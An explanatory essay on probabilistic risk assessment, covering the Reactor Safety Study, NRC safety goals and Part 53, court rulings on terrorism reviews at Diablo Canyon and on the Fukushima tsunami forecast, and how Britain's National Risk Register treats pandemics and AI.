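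The problem came up in a dispute over whether reactors would shut down automatically in an emergency. General Electric put the odds of an accident in which the shutdown system failed at less than 1 in 400 trillion. The AEC's staff thought the system itself would fail about 1 time in 1,000. Identical relays can all fail from a defect they share, and a manufacturing defect had already disabled the shutdown relays at a reactor in West Germany.

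### The Reactor Safety Study

In 1972 the AEC recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to estimate the probability of a major accident. Stephen Hanauer, the AEC adviser who interviewed him, wondered whether they dared to try "till we really know how". The work took three years, 60 people and about $4 million. By the time Rasmussen's team finished, Congress had abolished the AEC and given its regulatory work to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

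The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400, 1975) estimated the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. Most core melts would kill nobody, because the containment would hold back most of the radioactivity or the wind would carry it away from people.

| Event | One reactor, per year | 100 reactors, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Core melt | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 200 |
| 10 or more early deaths | 1 in 3 million | 1 in 30,000 |
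| 100 or more early deaths | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1,000 or more early deaths | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1 million |

The worst accident in the study would cause 3,300 early deaths and $14 billion of damage. The death toll was almost the same as the 1957 estimate, but this time the study gave a probability, about one in a billion per reactor per year. The executive summary compared the risk from 100 reactors with that of a meteorite hitting an American city.

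Rasmussen's team thought its probabilities were accurate to within a factor of five. It acknowledged that nobody could prove it had included every chain of events, but thought it had probably not missed any that mattered.

Congressman Morris Udall and others had misgivings about the Reactor Safety Study, and in 1977 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission asked a group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review it. The group's report, published in September 1978, praised the study's method and called event trees and fault trees the best available tool, provided there were enough data. But it found the error bounds "greatly understated", partly because the data were thin and partly because the study team had no good way to quantify common-cause failures. The group could not tell whether the probabilities themselves were too high or too low.

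The group was hardest on the executive summary, which Lewis thought was written to persuade the public that reactors were safe. The summary's charts counted only early deaths when comparing reactors with fires and plane crashes. Yet the study itself estimated that a one-in-a-million accident would cause about 170 extra cancers a year, mostly over a few decades, for a total in the thousands.

On January 18, 1979, the NRC (1979) withdrew any past endorsement of the executive summary and stated that it did not regard the study's overall accident probability as reliable. Its staff could still use the estimates to compare designs or rank accident sequences, but not as the main basis for a regulatory decision. This distinction was sensible because an error in a valve's failure rate will often affect two similar designs in much the same way and leave their ranking intact, although the total accident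 probability for either could be wrong by a factor of ten.

Two months later, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Cooling water escaped, the operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. Rasmussen's team had found that small leaks and operator error contributed substantially to the risk of a meltdown. The NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study*, a short history of the episode, credits the accident with saving the method, because the commissions that investigated it called for more risk assessment. The commissions had good reason, since regulators who had treated the study as a list of weak points, and ignored the comparison with meteorites, would have paid more attention to small leaks.

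Operating experience has not shown whether the estimate of 1 in 20,000 was right. American reactors had run for about 200 reactor-years when the study appeared, and for almost 4,000 by the end of 2025, according to Balch & Bingham's *NRC Proposes Key Changes to Reactor Licensing Regulations* (2026). At 1 in 20,000, the chance of at least one meltdown in 4,000 reactor-years is about 18%, so Three Mile Island doesn't refute the estimate. But one meltdown is statistically compatible with any rate from about 1 in 700 to 1 in 160,000. Plants have also changed since 1975, so the early years are weak evidence about the reactors running now. Operating records will never be able to check the estimate for the accident with odds of one in a billion.

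### The 1986 safety goals and the 2026 rules

By about 1970 the AEC's staff had an informal goal of keeping the probability of a major accident to no more than one in a million. In August 1986 the NRC adopted formal safety goals, based on the principle that nuclear plants should not add significantly to the other risks people face. It took "significantly" to mean more than 0.1%.

- For people living within about a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of their risk from all other accidents. About 5 in 10,000 Americans died in accidents each year, so the limit is about 1 in 2 million per year.
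- For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the risk from all other causes. About 2 in 1,000 Americans died of cancer each year, which makes the limit about 1 in 500,000 per year.

The Commission derived its threshold from well-measured death rates, but judging whether a plant meets it requires a risk assessment, with all the uncertainty that Lewis described. The goals are policy, not regulation, so an owner whose plant misses them has not broken a rule. The NRC's staff often use a simpler proxy, the probability of core damage, with a benchmark of 1 in 10,000 per year.

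In 2026 the Commission could have written the goals into law through its new licensing rules for advanced reactors, called Part 53, but chose not to. The rules took effect on April 29, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors and proposes streamlined path*. Risk assessment is central to Part 53, but companies can still apply under the older rules, where it mostly supplements detailed engineering requirements. K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) explains that Part 53 applicants propose their own measures of overall risk and their own targets, and that the targets are not a "real-time requirement" that a plant must continuously show it meets.

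Some members of the public asked for fixed numbers. One wanted the 1986 health limits in the text, and another feared that without specific requirements nobody could ensure that new reactors were as safe as existing ones. The NRC (2026) answered that the 1986 limits are one acceptable approach, that applicants may propose others, and that no single requirement determines whether a plant is "safe enough". Flexibility had a technical reason, since "core damage" may mean nothing in a reactor whose fuel is already molten. But it also means that each applicant suggests how much risk is acceptable and the Commission decides case by case whether to agree, which makes it harder for outsiders to tell what the standard is.

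Part 53 contains one firm figure, a limit on radiation dose. According to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026), a person at the edge of the site must receive no more than 25 rem in two hours during any of a set of standard accidents that every design must withstand. The average American receives about 0.6 rem a year from all sources. The NRC calls the limit a design tool and does not present 25 rem as an acceptable dose. Engineers can check a design against the limit without estimating how often those accidents will happen. On July 1, the NRC (2026) proposed making its licensing rules for other power reactors more "risk-informed" too.

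### Terrorism at Diablo Canyon

Probabilistic risk assessment needs failure records, and there are none for terrorist attacks on American reactors. An attack would also be an especially dangerous source of common-cause failure, because the attacker would try to disable the backup systems together.

In December 2001, three months after the September 11 attacks, Pacific Gas & Electric applied to store spent fuel in up to 140 steel and concrete casks at Diablo Canyon, its nuclear plant on the California coast. The local group San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace, the Sierra Club and a private citizen wanted the environmental review to cover an attack on the casks. The NRC refused and gave four reasons, all of which the Ninth Circuit rejected in *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2006).

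The NRC argued that an attack was too far removed from the expected consequences of granting a license, citing a Supreme Court decision that agencies need study only effects with a reasonably close causal link to a change in the environment. The judges replied that the decision concerned the psychological harm that fear of an accident might cause neighbors of Three Mile Island, and that the Supreme Court had expressly distinguished that harm from the effects of an accident itself. They said the proper question was whether an attack was "remote and highly speculative", and that the NRC could not reasonably describe it that way while conducting a "top to bottom" review of security against the same threat. The NRC had also failed to answer the claim that the casks would make Diablo Canyon a more likely target.

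The NRC next argued that nobody could determine the risk of an attack, so any analysis would be meaningless. The judges rejected this argument because the agency could study the likely weapons, the weak points of the casks and how much radioactivity would escape without knowing the odds of an attack. In 1983 the NRC had itself recommended using scenarios and expert judgment, qualitative if necessary, to analyze accidents that might start with an earthquake or sabotage. The judges found no law that let an agency drop a danger from its analysis by labeling it "unquantifiable".

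The judges also doubted that the risk was unquantifiable, citing the Department of Homeland Security's national alert system. This argument was unconvincing because a national alert level does not indicate the odds at a particular plant, but the ruling did not depend on it.

The NRC correctly argued that agencies had not been required to analyze a worst case since 1986. The judges replied that the groups had asked for the range of damage an attack would probably do, not for a worst-case analysis. They reasoned that an event is not a worst case merely because it is improbable or its probability is unknown.

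The NRC's remaining argument was that a public process was the wrong place for sensitive security matters. The judges held that the need for secrecy might change the procedure but did not remove the duty. An agency could study an attack without publishing the details, and members of the public could submit information even if they never saw the agency's own.

Three years later, the Third Circuit disagreed with the Ninth in *New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2009). New Jersey wanted the NRC to study an aircraft attack before it renewed the Oyster Creek plant's license for twenty years. The court held that the link between the license and an attack was too remote to require a study. An attack could happen only if a terrorist committed a crime and every agency responsible for preventing it failed, and the NRC has no authority over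 the airspace. The judges noted that renewing a license changes less than building a new facility, but they also rejected the Ninth Circuit's test outright.

The Third Circuit added that the NRC had done enough anyway. In a general study covering all plants, the agency had written that it could not accurately quantify the threat of sabotage, that the risk was small, and that any release would be no worse than one from a severe accident that began inside the plant. The claim about the size of a release is easier to defend than the claim that the risk is small, because estimating the damage from an attack doesn't require knowing the odds, while calling the risk small requires some idea of them. The court agreed that an agency cannot escape its duty just by asserting that a risk is unquantifiable. But it required New Jersey to show that the NRC could do a more meaningful analysis, and New Jersey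 had not.

In the Galveston oil case, the Fifth Circuit had refused to place that burden on the Sierra Club. The burden is heavy in security cases because the agency holds most of the relevant information and keeps it secret.

In August 2007 the NRC staff published a supplement to the environmental assessment for the Diablo Canyon casks, examining the effects of an attack. With help from law enforcement and intelligence agencies, they chose "plausible" scenarios such as a ground assault and the impact of a large aircraft. They judged that even in the most severe scenario, the nearest resident's dose would likely be well below 5 rem. They could not readily quantify the probability of an attack, but "qualitatively assessed" it as acceptable. They concluded that the storage site would have no significant effect on the environment and that no full impact statement was necessary.

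Mothers for Peace suspected that the NRC staff had left out the most serious attacks. The group had proposed a scenario in which an attacker sets fire to the fuel and its zirconium casing and contaminates a wide area, and it inferred from the staff's low dose estimates that they had not considered this. It also objected to the NRC's "Ease" indicator, which rates how hard an act of sabotage would be by the time, complexity and technology involved. The group argued that the staff had used this indicator as a proxy for probability to screen out credible attacks. It asked for a closed hearing to examine the scenarios, and the NRC refused.

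In the Ninth Circuit's *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2011), the same three judges upheld both the Commission's risk assessment and its refusal to hold a closed hearing. They found that no statute required such a hearing, that the staff had assured the Commission that the fire scenario did not change their conclusion, and that the group had raised the "Ease" indicator too late. The 2006 ruling had forced the agency to assess the risk and record its findings, but the license stood, and the group could not check the scenarios behind those findings.

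The NRC still maintained that it had no duty to study terrorism in other parts of the country. That position is probably easier to defend now that the Supreme Court has told judges to defer to agencies on the scope of a review. On July 8 the NRC (2026) proposed to limit its environmental reviews to impacts within its statutory authority. If the NRC takes the Third Circuit's view of its authority over airspace, it could leave out attacks from the air even in California.

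## The Fukushima tsunami forecast in the Japanese courts

At Diablo Canyon, American regulators argued that nobody could determine the risk of an attack. In Japan, a government committee estimated the odds of a tsunami-producing earthquake off the coast where the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant stood, and published them nearly nine years before a tsunami wrecked the plant. The committee's parent body later graded its confidence in the estimate as slightly low. No rule specified what the plant's owner or its regulator had to do with a forecast of that quality, and Japanese courts have disagreed about what they should have done.

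### The 2002 evaluation

Japan set up the Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion after the 1995 Kobe earthquake because research findings had not been reaching the officials who plan for disasters. In July 2002 its Earthquake Research Committee published a long-term evaluation of the Japan Trench, where one tectonic plate slides under another off the Pacific coast. The evaluation covered "tsunami earthquakes", which people barely feel but which raise large waves. The committee estimated that one of about magnitude 8 had around a 20% chance of occurring somewhere along the trench within 30 years and a 30% chance within 50, according to the Supreme Court of Japan's *Case seeking restoration, etc* (2022).

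The committee had counted three such earthquakes in about 400 years, in 1611, 1677 and 1896. It assumed that they occur at random at a constant average rate, so the chance of at least one in 30 years was:

1 − e^(−3 × 30/400) ≈ 20%.

None of the three earthquakes had occurred off Fukushima. The committee reasoned that the next one could occur anywhere along the trench, because the plates have the same structure along its whole length. It estimated the probability for any particular stretch of about 200 kilometers, such as the one off Fukushima, at about 6% in 30 years, or roughly 1 in 500 a year.

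The disaster-planning staff of Japan's Cabinet Office would have preferred the committee not to publish the forecast. They objected that the data were thin and that heavy spending on such an uncertain basis needed careful debate. The two sides agreed on a sentence in the preface warning that the figures contained errors and that disaster planners should bear this in mind. In March 2003 the Headquarters graded its confidence in its 18 forecasts of this type from A (high) to D (low). It gave this one an A for the size of the earthquake, but a C, or "slightly low", for both location and probability. The C for probability meant that the probability estimate was unreliable, not that the earthquake was unlikely. The Tokyo High Court set out this history in a 2025 judgment published by the Courts of Japan.

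### What the regulator and TEPCO did

In August 2002 the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, then Japan's nuclear regulator, asked the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) to calculate how high a tsunami the evaluation implied at Fukushima Daiichi. A TEPCO engineer resisted for about 40 minutes, and the agency settled for an inquiry into how the committee had reached its conclusion. The engineer consulted a committee member who had opposed that conclusion. TEPCO then told the agency that it would deal with the forecast in a research project on tsunami probabilities, and the agency did not object.

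TEPCO relied on a method that the Japan Society of Civil Engineers had published in February 2002, which assumed no such earthquake off Fukushima. Of the 29 members of the panel that developed the method, 17 worked for power companies, their affiliates or contractors. The High Court found no evidence that the panel's discussions were biased, and noted that American regulators had ranked the method among the most advanced in the world.

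In 2006 the agency told all operators to recheck their plants under new guidelines, which covered extremely rare tsunamis that could still occur during a plant's lifetime. TEPCO's engineers expected the reviewers to insist on using the 2002 evaluation, so a TEPCO affiliate applied a model of the 1896 earthquake to the sea off Fukushima and calculated the waves. By April 2008 it had reported a maximum height of 15.707 meters above sea level, at the southeast of the site. The plant's original license had assumed a tsunami of 3.122 meters. The buildings of reactors 1 to 4 stood on ground 10 meters above sea level, and the affiliate calculated that the water around reactor 4 would be 2 to 2.6 meters deep.

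On June 10, 2008, the engineers presented the result to Sakae Muto, the deputy head of TEPCO's nuclear division, and it surprised everyone who had not already seen it. A wall alone would have to be about 10 meters high to keep the water out, on ground already 10 meters above the sea. The engineers told Muto that the evaluation gave no clear grounds for its conclusion, but that the conclusion could not be ruled out scientifically. In July, Muto decided that TEPCO would ask the civil engineers' society to study the evaluation, and would build whatever defenses the society's findings called for.

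Japan Atomic Power had the same forecast to consider at its Tokai No. 2 plant farther south. It went along with TEPCO's plan for the official recheck, although someone at an internal meeting asked whether such a delay was acceptable. But it began tsunami works in December 2008, and by September 2009 it had built an embankment and fitted flood doors and shutters, which the High Court later judged inadequate as waterproofing.

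TEPCO was still waiting for the society's findings when a magnitude 9.0 earthquake struck on March 11, 2011. The tsunami came over the east side of the site as well as the southeast and flooded it up to 5.5 meters deep. Reactors 1 to 4 lost all their emergency generators, and the cores of the three that had been running were badly damaged.

### Foreseeability and prevention

To decide who was at fault, a court asks whether the defendant should have anticipated a tsunami higher than the site (foreseeability), and whether the measures that would probably have followed would have prevented the accident. A claim fails if the answer to either question is no.

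In its 2022 judgment, the Supreme Court did not decide whether anyone could have foreseen the tsunami, although TRT World reported that it had found that nobody could.

| Ruling | Defendant | Was it foreseeable? | Would measures have prevented the accident? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sendai High Court, 2020 | The state | Yes, by the end of 2002 | Presumed so | Liable |
| Tokyo High Court, 2021 | The state | No | No | Not liable |
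| Supreme Court, 2022 | The state | Not decided | No | Not liable |
| Tokyo District Court, 2022 | Five former directors | Yes | Yes, for four of them | ¥13.3 trillion |
| Supreme Court, March 2025 | Former executives (criminal case) | Not proved | Not decided | Acquitted |
| Tokyo High Court, June 2025 | Former directors | No | Not needed for the ruling | Not liable |

Evacuees who sue TEPCO do not have to prove fault, because Japanese law holds nuclear operators liable for accident damage even if they were not negligent. Disputes over the forecast have therefore mattered most in cases against the state and TEPCO's executives.

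### The state's liability

The evacuees argued that the minister responsible for nuclear safety should have ordered TEPCO to protect the plant. In September 2020 the Sendai High Court agreed. It presumed that an order would have worked, because the state had not shown otherwise. Four months later the Tokyo High Court rejected a similar claim. Jiji Press's *福島第1原発事故、国の責任否定 津波予見できず* (2021) reported the court's holding that the state could not have foreseen the tsunami from an evaluation that conflicted with the civil engineers' method.

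On June 17, 2022, the Supreme Court of Japan ruled for the state by three to one. The majority thought that if the minister had issued the order, TEPCO would probably have built a seawall to stop the tsunami in the 2008 calculation, which they accepted as a reasonable estimate of the worst case imaginable at the time. Such a wall would have protected mainly the southeast side of the plant. The real tsunami was much larger and also came from the east, so the accident would quite possibly have happened anyway.

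Justice Koichi Kusano agreed that a seawall would have been too small for the tsunami that came. He also considered what would have happened if the earthquake had been only as large as the committee forecast. He concluded that the plant would probably have survived without a wall, because outside power would have remained available or workers could have restored it in time. That outcome depended partly on coincidences, such as reactor 4 being shut down and reactor 3 drawing its power through reactor 2, and Kusano wrote that he was "filled with horror" at them.

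Justice Mamoru Miura dissented on both questions. He thought the minister could have recognized the danger by about July 2003. The C grades reflected a shortage of earthquake records, but he did not think this justified ignoring the evaluation, because the law required protection against even extremely rare disasters. All the emergency power equipment for reactors 1 to 4 was on the ground floor or in basements, where one flood could disable it. He therefore thought TEPCO should have made the buildings watertight while it built a wall, and that it would have had more than seven years to do so.

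The majority replied that experts before 2011 had not regarded a seawall as insufficient. Miura answered that TEPCO had never published its calculation, so experts had no chance to discuss how to respond to it. He seems right about this, and the flood doors at Tokai show that at least one company had thought of combining barriers with protection for the buildings. Less convincingly, he argued that waterproofing designed for about 2.6 meters of water would have withstood as much as 5.5 meters. He based this on the safety margin that engineers would have added and on the lack of significant damage to the walls and pillars of the main buildings.

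Later courts have followed the majority. In January 2024 the Tokyo High Court held that the state was not liable whether or not it could have foreseen the tsunami, according to a summary of *福島第一原発事故損害賠償請求控訴、同附帯控訴事件* (2024). Nippon.com's *The State of Fukushima’s Recovery 15 Years after 3/11* reports that the Supreme Court dismissed appeals in nine more evacuee cases on January 22, 2026, leaving only TEPCO liable.

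On September 2, 2026, the Osaka District Court ruled on a ¥2.9 billion claim by 221 evacuees. It ordered TEPCO to pay some of them about ¥90 million in total, but held that regulation could hardly have prevented the accident (Zhang, *日本一法院判决东电赔偿福岛核事故避难者*, 2026). On October 16, the Sendai High Court ordered TEPCO to pay in another residents' case (Caixin, *福岛核事故15年后东电公司再遭判赔 废炉作业仍棘手*, 2026).

### The award against the directors and its reversal

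TEPCO's shareholders sued five former directors on the company's behalf. In July 2022 the Tokyo District Court ordered four of them to pay TEPCO ¥13.321 trillion, or $94 billion at the time (Yamaguchi, 2022, *Japan court holds utility execs liable for Fukushima crisis*). The sum consisted of ¥1.615 trillion for decommissioning and contaminated water, ¥7.0834 trillion for compensation to victims and ¥4.6226 trillion for cleaning up contaminated land. The fifth director had also failed in his duty, but only from July 2010, when it was probably too late to prevent the accident.

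The District Court found that the 2002 evaluation had "a considerable scientific reliability" because leading researchers had compiled it, and took a similar view of the 2008 calculation. It held that nuclear operators must guard against an accident even if the possibility is remote, according to The Asahi Shimbun's *‘Angry’ court ruling blasts former TEPCO execs’ inaction* (2022).

The Tokyo High Court reversed the award on June 6, 2025, although it accepted that the shareholders did not have to prove the directors could have foreseen a tsunami as large as the real one. The court reasoned that any tsunami above 10 meters might have disabled the plant.

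But the High Court reasoned that if such a tsunami could arrive at any time, the directors could not responsibly have kept the reactors running for the years it would take to build defenses. They would have had to shut down both Fukushima Daiichi and its sister plant, Fukushima Daini, which the calculation also showed flooding. The two plants supplied about 23% of the electricity used in TEPCO's area. Their fuel cost about half a yen per kilowatt-hour, compared with 7 to 11 yen for the fossil fuel that would replace it. The judges concluded that the forecast had to be reliable enough to justify a shutdown even to people who cared most about the power supply.

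The judges held that the evaluation was not reliable enough. The committee had shown little positive evidence that the whole trench behaved alike, and the Headquarters had given the forecast two C grades. The national disaster council and two prefectures had left an earthquake off Fukushima out of their plans. The safety agency had not told TEPCO to act on the evaluation, and none of the academics TEPCO consulted had urged a shutdown. The High Court said TEPCO should have respected the evaluation, but saw nothing unreasonable in Muto's decision to have it checked first. One of the plaintiffs said they would appeal to the Supreme Court (Arab News Japan, 2025).

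### The criminal case

Prosecutors twice declined to charge TEPCO's executives, but in 2015 a panel of citizens forced a trial over the deaths of more than 40 hospital patients after the evacuation, according to TRT World's *Japan court acquits ex-TEPCO bosses over Fukushima disaster*. One defendant, Ichiro Takekuro, told the court it was "difficult to deal with issues that are uncertain and obscure". The Tokyo District Court acquitted all three defendants in 2019, and the Tokyo High Court upheld the acquittals in 2023.

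The lawyers appointed to prosecute the case argued that TEPCO should have stopped the reactors until it had built a seawall, not that it could have finished one in time. The judges therefore had to decide whether the forecast justified a shutdown. On March 5, 2025, the Supreme Court upheld the acquittals of the two surviving defendants. It accepted that the evaluation had not shown a "realistic possibility" of a tsunami above 10 meters. The third defendant, the former chairman Tsunehisa Katsumata, had died the previous October.

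Kusano also sat in this case. In an opinion quoted by Maeda (2025) in *東電原発事故刑事上告審決定*, he wrote that prosecutors might have accused the executives of failing to report the 2008 calculation promptly to the state. TEPCO's duty to report the calculation did not depend on whether it was correct. Kusano thought that such a failure might have helped cause the accident, but no court examined it because the prosecution had not included it in the charge.

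### Whether the courts demanded too much certainty

The criminal courts had good reason to demand strong evidence, since the defendants faced prison. The High Court's argument in the shareholders' case is harder to defend. It reasoned that a very serious accident called for a shutdown, and that a shutdown called for strong evidence. This makes liability harder to establish as the possible harm grows, whereas in a cost-benefit calculation a larger harm justifies precautions at a lower probability.

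The High Court could have considered whether the forecast justified a cheaper measure than a shutdown, such as sealing the rooms that housed the emergency power equipment, but it said the reactors could not have kept running during that work either. However, a manager had told TEPCO's executives in February 2009 that the agency's rules for the recheck allowed construction to come after the report. In practice, regulators were prepared to let plants run while their owners made them safer.

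The judges also counted the safety agency's silence against the forecast. But TEPCO had run the plant for almost three years without reporting the 15.7-meter figure to the agency, so the agency's silence during that time was not evidence that the figure was unimportant.

TEPCO's probability estimates were also unstable. In 2004 a contractor put the annual probability of a 10-meter tsunami at reactor 4 at slightly below 1 in 100,000. The contractor gave equal weight to the committee's view and to the view that such earthquakes recur only where they have happened before. A second study, which TEPCO commissioned in 2009 and received shortly after the accident, put the figure at slightly below 1 in 10,000. Miura noted that the International Atomic Energy Agency's target for severe core damage from all causes at existing reactors was also about 1 in 10,000 a year.

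The High Court warned against comparing the two kinds of figure because a tsunami that reaches a site does not always damage a reactor core. That is true in general, but the court also found that water about a meter deep could have cut off all power to these reactors.

Experts did not agree either. In 2004, six seismologists gave an average weight of 60% to the committee's view that a tsunami earthquake could strike anywhere along the trench. In a more detailed survey in 2008, eight gave 32.5% to the view that such earthquakes would occur only where they had before, 28.75% to smaller ones in the south and 38.75% to full-sized ones anywhere. About two thirds of the weight therefore went to a tsunami earthquake off Fukushima, but less than 40% went to one as large as TEPCO had modeled.

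The best defense of the courts is that hindsight makes this forecast look more decisive than it was. It was one of 18, all of which were graded C or higher for location, and all but two for probability. A rule that made operators act on every forecast graded C or higher would have covered almost all of them. The 2011 earthquake also released more than 20 times as much energy as the one the committee had forecast, and broke a much longer section of the trench. Justice Hiroyuki Kanno, in the 2022 case, compared the claim against the state to blaming a hospital for lacking a treatment that no medical standard yet required. Even so, he found it hard not to feel that both TEPCO and the state had been far too slow.

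This defense is a strong argument against personal liability of ¥13 trillion, but a much weaker excuse for TEPCO's keeping the calculation from its regulator. By 2008 TEPCO had more than a general forecast for a long coast, because its own contractor had calculated that the tsunami in that forecast would put more than two meters of water around a reactor building.

The High Court thought the standard should change. It expected earthquake science to remain unable to predict tsunamis much more precisely, and wrote that directors of nuclear companies should now be held responsible for dangers they can foresee only in more general terms. It did not say whether a forecast graded C would meet that standard.

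## National risk registers in Britain and the United States

In Britain, a government department takes charge of each major emergency the country might face, whereas Japan had no rule about who had to act on its earthquake committee's tsunami forecast. The British department assesses the emergency for the National Risk Register, a list in which most risks have separate scores for likelihood and impact. The UK government published the newest edition, *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), on July 14, 2026. It is the public version of the classified National Security Risk Assessment.

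Ministers have published the register since 2008 as a matter of policy, though no statute requires them to. The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 requires councils, emergency services and other local bodies to assess the risk of emergencies and plan for them. It defines an emergency as an event that threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or national security.

The national assessment borrows this definition. Under internal guidance for an earlier edition, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) published as evidence, a risk was included only if it met the Act's test or seriously threatened national security. It also generally needed evidence of at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of occurring in the next year. (The guidance converts this to 0.00001%, which is a hundred times too small.) The risk from the stretch of the Japan Trench off Fukushima, at about 1 in 500 a year, would have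 been well above the likelihood threshold.

An attack could qualify without a probability if there was credible evidence that somebody had the intent and the capability to carry it out, and that the country was vulnerable to it. This is close to what the judges in the Diablo Canyon case told American nuclear regulators to study.

### Scenarios and scores

The department that owns a risk first describes a *reasonable worst-case scenario*, the worst plausible version of the event, excluding highly unlikely variations. Like the American worst-case rule for impact statements, the British method does not specify how many things to assume will go wrong at once. The department decides, and panels of outside experts then challenge the result.

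The department next estimates the scenario's likelihood and impact. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2025* (2025) sets out the scales, and the 2026 edition keeps the same likelihood bands.

| Score | Chance of the scenario | Deaths | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | below 0.2% | 1–8 | millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 9–40 | tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | 41–200 | hundreds of millions |
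| 4 | 5–25% | 201–1,000 | billions |
| 5 | above 25% | more than 1,000 | tens of billions |

Departments score each risk from 0 to 5 on seven kinds of harm, including deaths, economic cost, disruption to essential services, environmental damage and public outrage. Officials combine these into one overall impact score.

The likelihood is the chance that the scenario happens at least once within five years for accidents and natural hazards, or within two years for attacks, because attackers' intentions can change quickly. A score of 4 therefore implies an annual chance of roughly 1% to 6% for a flood, but 3% to 13% for a cyberattack.

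Each score also has a confidence rating, which depends on the quality of the evidence, the assumptions behind the analysis and outside events that could change the result. In the individual entries, lines extending from a dot show the uncertainty. The matrix that compares all the risks shows only a number for each one, so a reader who looks only at the matrix can't tell a well-measured risk from a rough guess.

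The scores can change a great deal between editions. In 2025 the loss of drinking water had an impact score of 1, or minor. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) reports that the score rose to 5, or catastrophic, after further analysis showed that the effects on essential services would be much worse than officials had thought. The guide does not suggest that the water system deteriorated that much in a year.

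### A pandemic on the matrix

The 2026 edition gives a pandemic an impact score of 5 and a likelihood score of 4. It assumes that up to half the population falls ill. An internal version of the entry, also published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, shows where the rest of the scenario comes from. It assumed that 4% of people with symptoms would need hospital care and that 2.5% would die. With a population of about 67 million:

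- 67 million × 50% = 33.5 million people ill;
- 33.5 million × 4% = 1.34 million in hospital;
- 33.5 million × 2.5% ≈ 840,000 deaths.

The 2025 edition used the same totals. They describe an unmitigated pandemic, meaning one that nobody, including the government, does anything to slow.

The likelihood score of 4 means a chance of between 5% and 25% in five years. Multiplying that chance by 840,000 deaths gives an expected toll of between 42,000 and 210,000. That range is narrow compared with the estimates in the disputes over reactors and particle colliders, because pandemics have happened often enough to provide some evidence. But the impact scale gives the same score for deaths, 5, to an accident that kills 1,001 people and a pandemic that kills 840,000.

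### Where AI appears

The 2026 edition has 87 standalone risks and eight linked scenarios. The government treats AI separately, as a *chronic* risk, which is a long-term challenge, such as climate change, that gradually erodes the economy, security or way of life. The register's matrix is for *acute* risks, which are discrete events that need an emergency response. But departments must show how AI might cause or worsen the acute risks they are responsible for. The guide's example is that AI can make cyberattacks faster and easier to launch by automating them.

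The UK government assesses 26 chronic risks in a separate document, *Chronic risks analysis* (2025). The document explains that probabilistic methods work less well for systemic and enduring problems. Officials reviewed the current evidence, held workshops on how each risk might develop, and mapped its effects on other risks, rather than scoring likelihoods. In one suggested exercise, AI-designed ransomware spreads while companies cannot find enough security staff to fight it. The document lists possible measures against each risk, but warns that these may not represent current policy.

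In February 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. The security minister, Dan Jarvis, replied that the 2025 edition referred to AI as a chronic risk, according to the Cabinet Office's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He added that the science department has its own AI risk register, which does include loss of control, but he did not give a likelihood or an impact for that risk.

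Calling AI a chronic risk makes sense for its effects on jobs or public trust, which are likely to build up over years. The label fits loss of control poorly, because that could happen suddenly and require an emergency response, which would meet the government's definition of an acute risk. The 2025 edition's examples of harm from AI were also fairly mild: more misinformation, and a less competitive economy if the country handled the technology badly. The science department's register names loss of control and assigns someone to look for it, but local emergency planners work from the national assessment, which gives them no scenario to prepare for.

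### Planning for the wrong pandemic

Before 2020, other countries regarded the British system as a model. For a decade the register had ranked a pandemic among the gravest risks, but its scenario was about influenza. An earlier entry, since published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, allowed for up to 750,000 deaths from a new flu virus. Other kinds of new disease had a separate entry with a much milder scenario.

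The House of Lords' *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021) highlighted the figure of 100 deaths in that milder entry. In a debate on the report, the committee's chairman, Lord Arbuthnot, contrasted this with about 211,000 deaths from COVID-19 by January 2023 (Hansard, 2023). The comparison is slightly unfair, since the 100 deaths referred to a contained outbreak and the register also had a scenario for a pandemic worse than COVID-19, although officials had based that scenario on the wrong kind of virus.

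The committee also found a bias against unlikely but severe risks. The assessment's two-year horizon at the time probably contributed to this. An event with a 1 in 500 chance each year has only a 0.4% chance of happening within two years, but an 18% chance within a century. The committee also criticised the assessment for ignoring how one disaster can set off another. The internal guidance supports this criticism, because under it departments were asked to list linked risks but only single events were scored.

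The committee thought the whole process was needlessly secret. Local responders, charities and businesses struggled to get the information they needed to prepare. Committee members saw a restricted version of the national assessment but could not discuss its contents in their report. They concluded that it was not rigorous enough to justify people's confidence in it.

The Cabinet Office had meanwhile asked engineers to review the method. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Building resilience*, published in 2023, advised organizations to base decisions on impact and preparedness, with less focus on likelihood. It also recommended considering several scenarios for each risk. Britain's electricity system operator, for example, publishes four paths for energy supply and demand up to 2050 and looks for investments that would make sense on any of them.

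Giving likelihood less weight helps when nobody can estimate it, but a government still needs another way to divide a limited budget among dozens of terrible scenarios. The Academy's advice is most useful for measures that help in many emergencies, such as spare hospital capacity or backup power, because planners don't need to know which disaster is coming.

The Covid-19 Inquiry's first report, published in July 2024, concluded that the United Kingdom had prepared for the wrong pandemic. The government's only pandemic strategy dated from 2011 and was about influenza. The Inquiry criticized the reliance on a single scenario and found that planners had focused on coping with a pandemic's effects and neglected ways to prevent or limit its spread.

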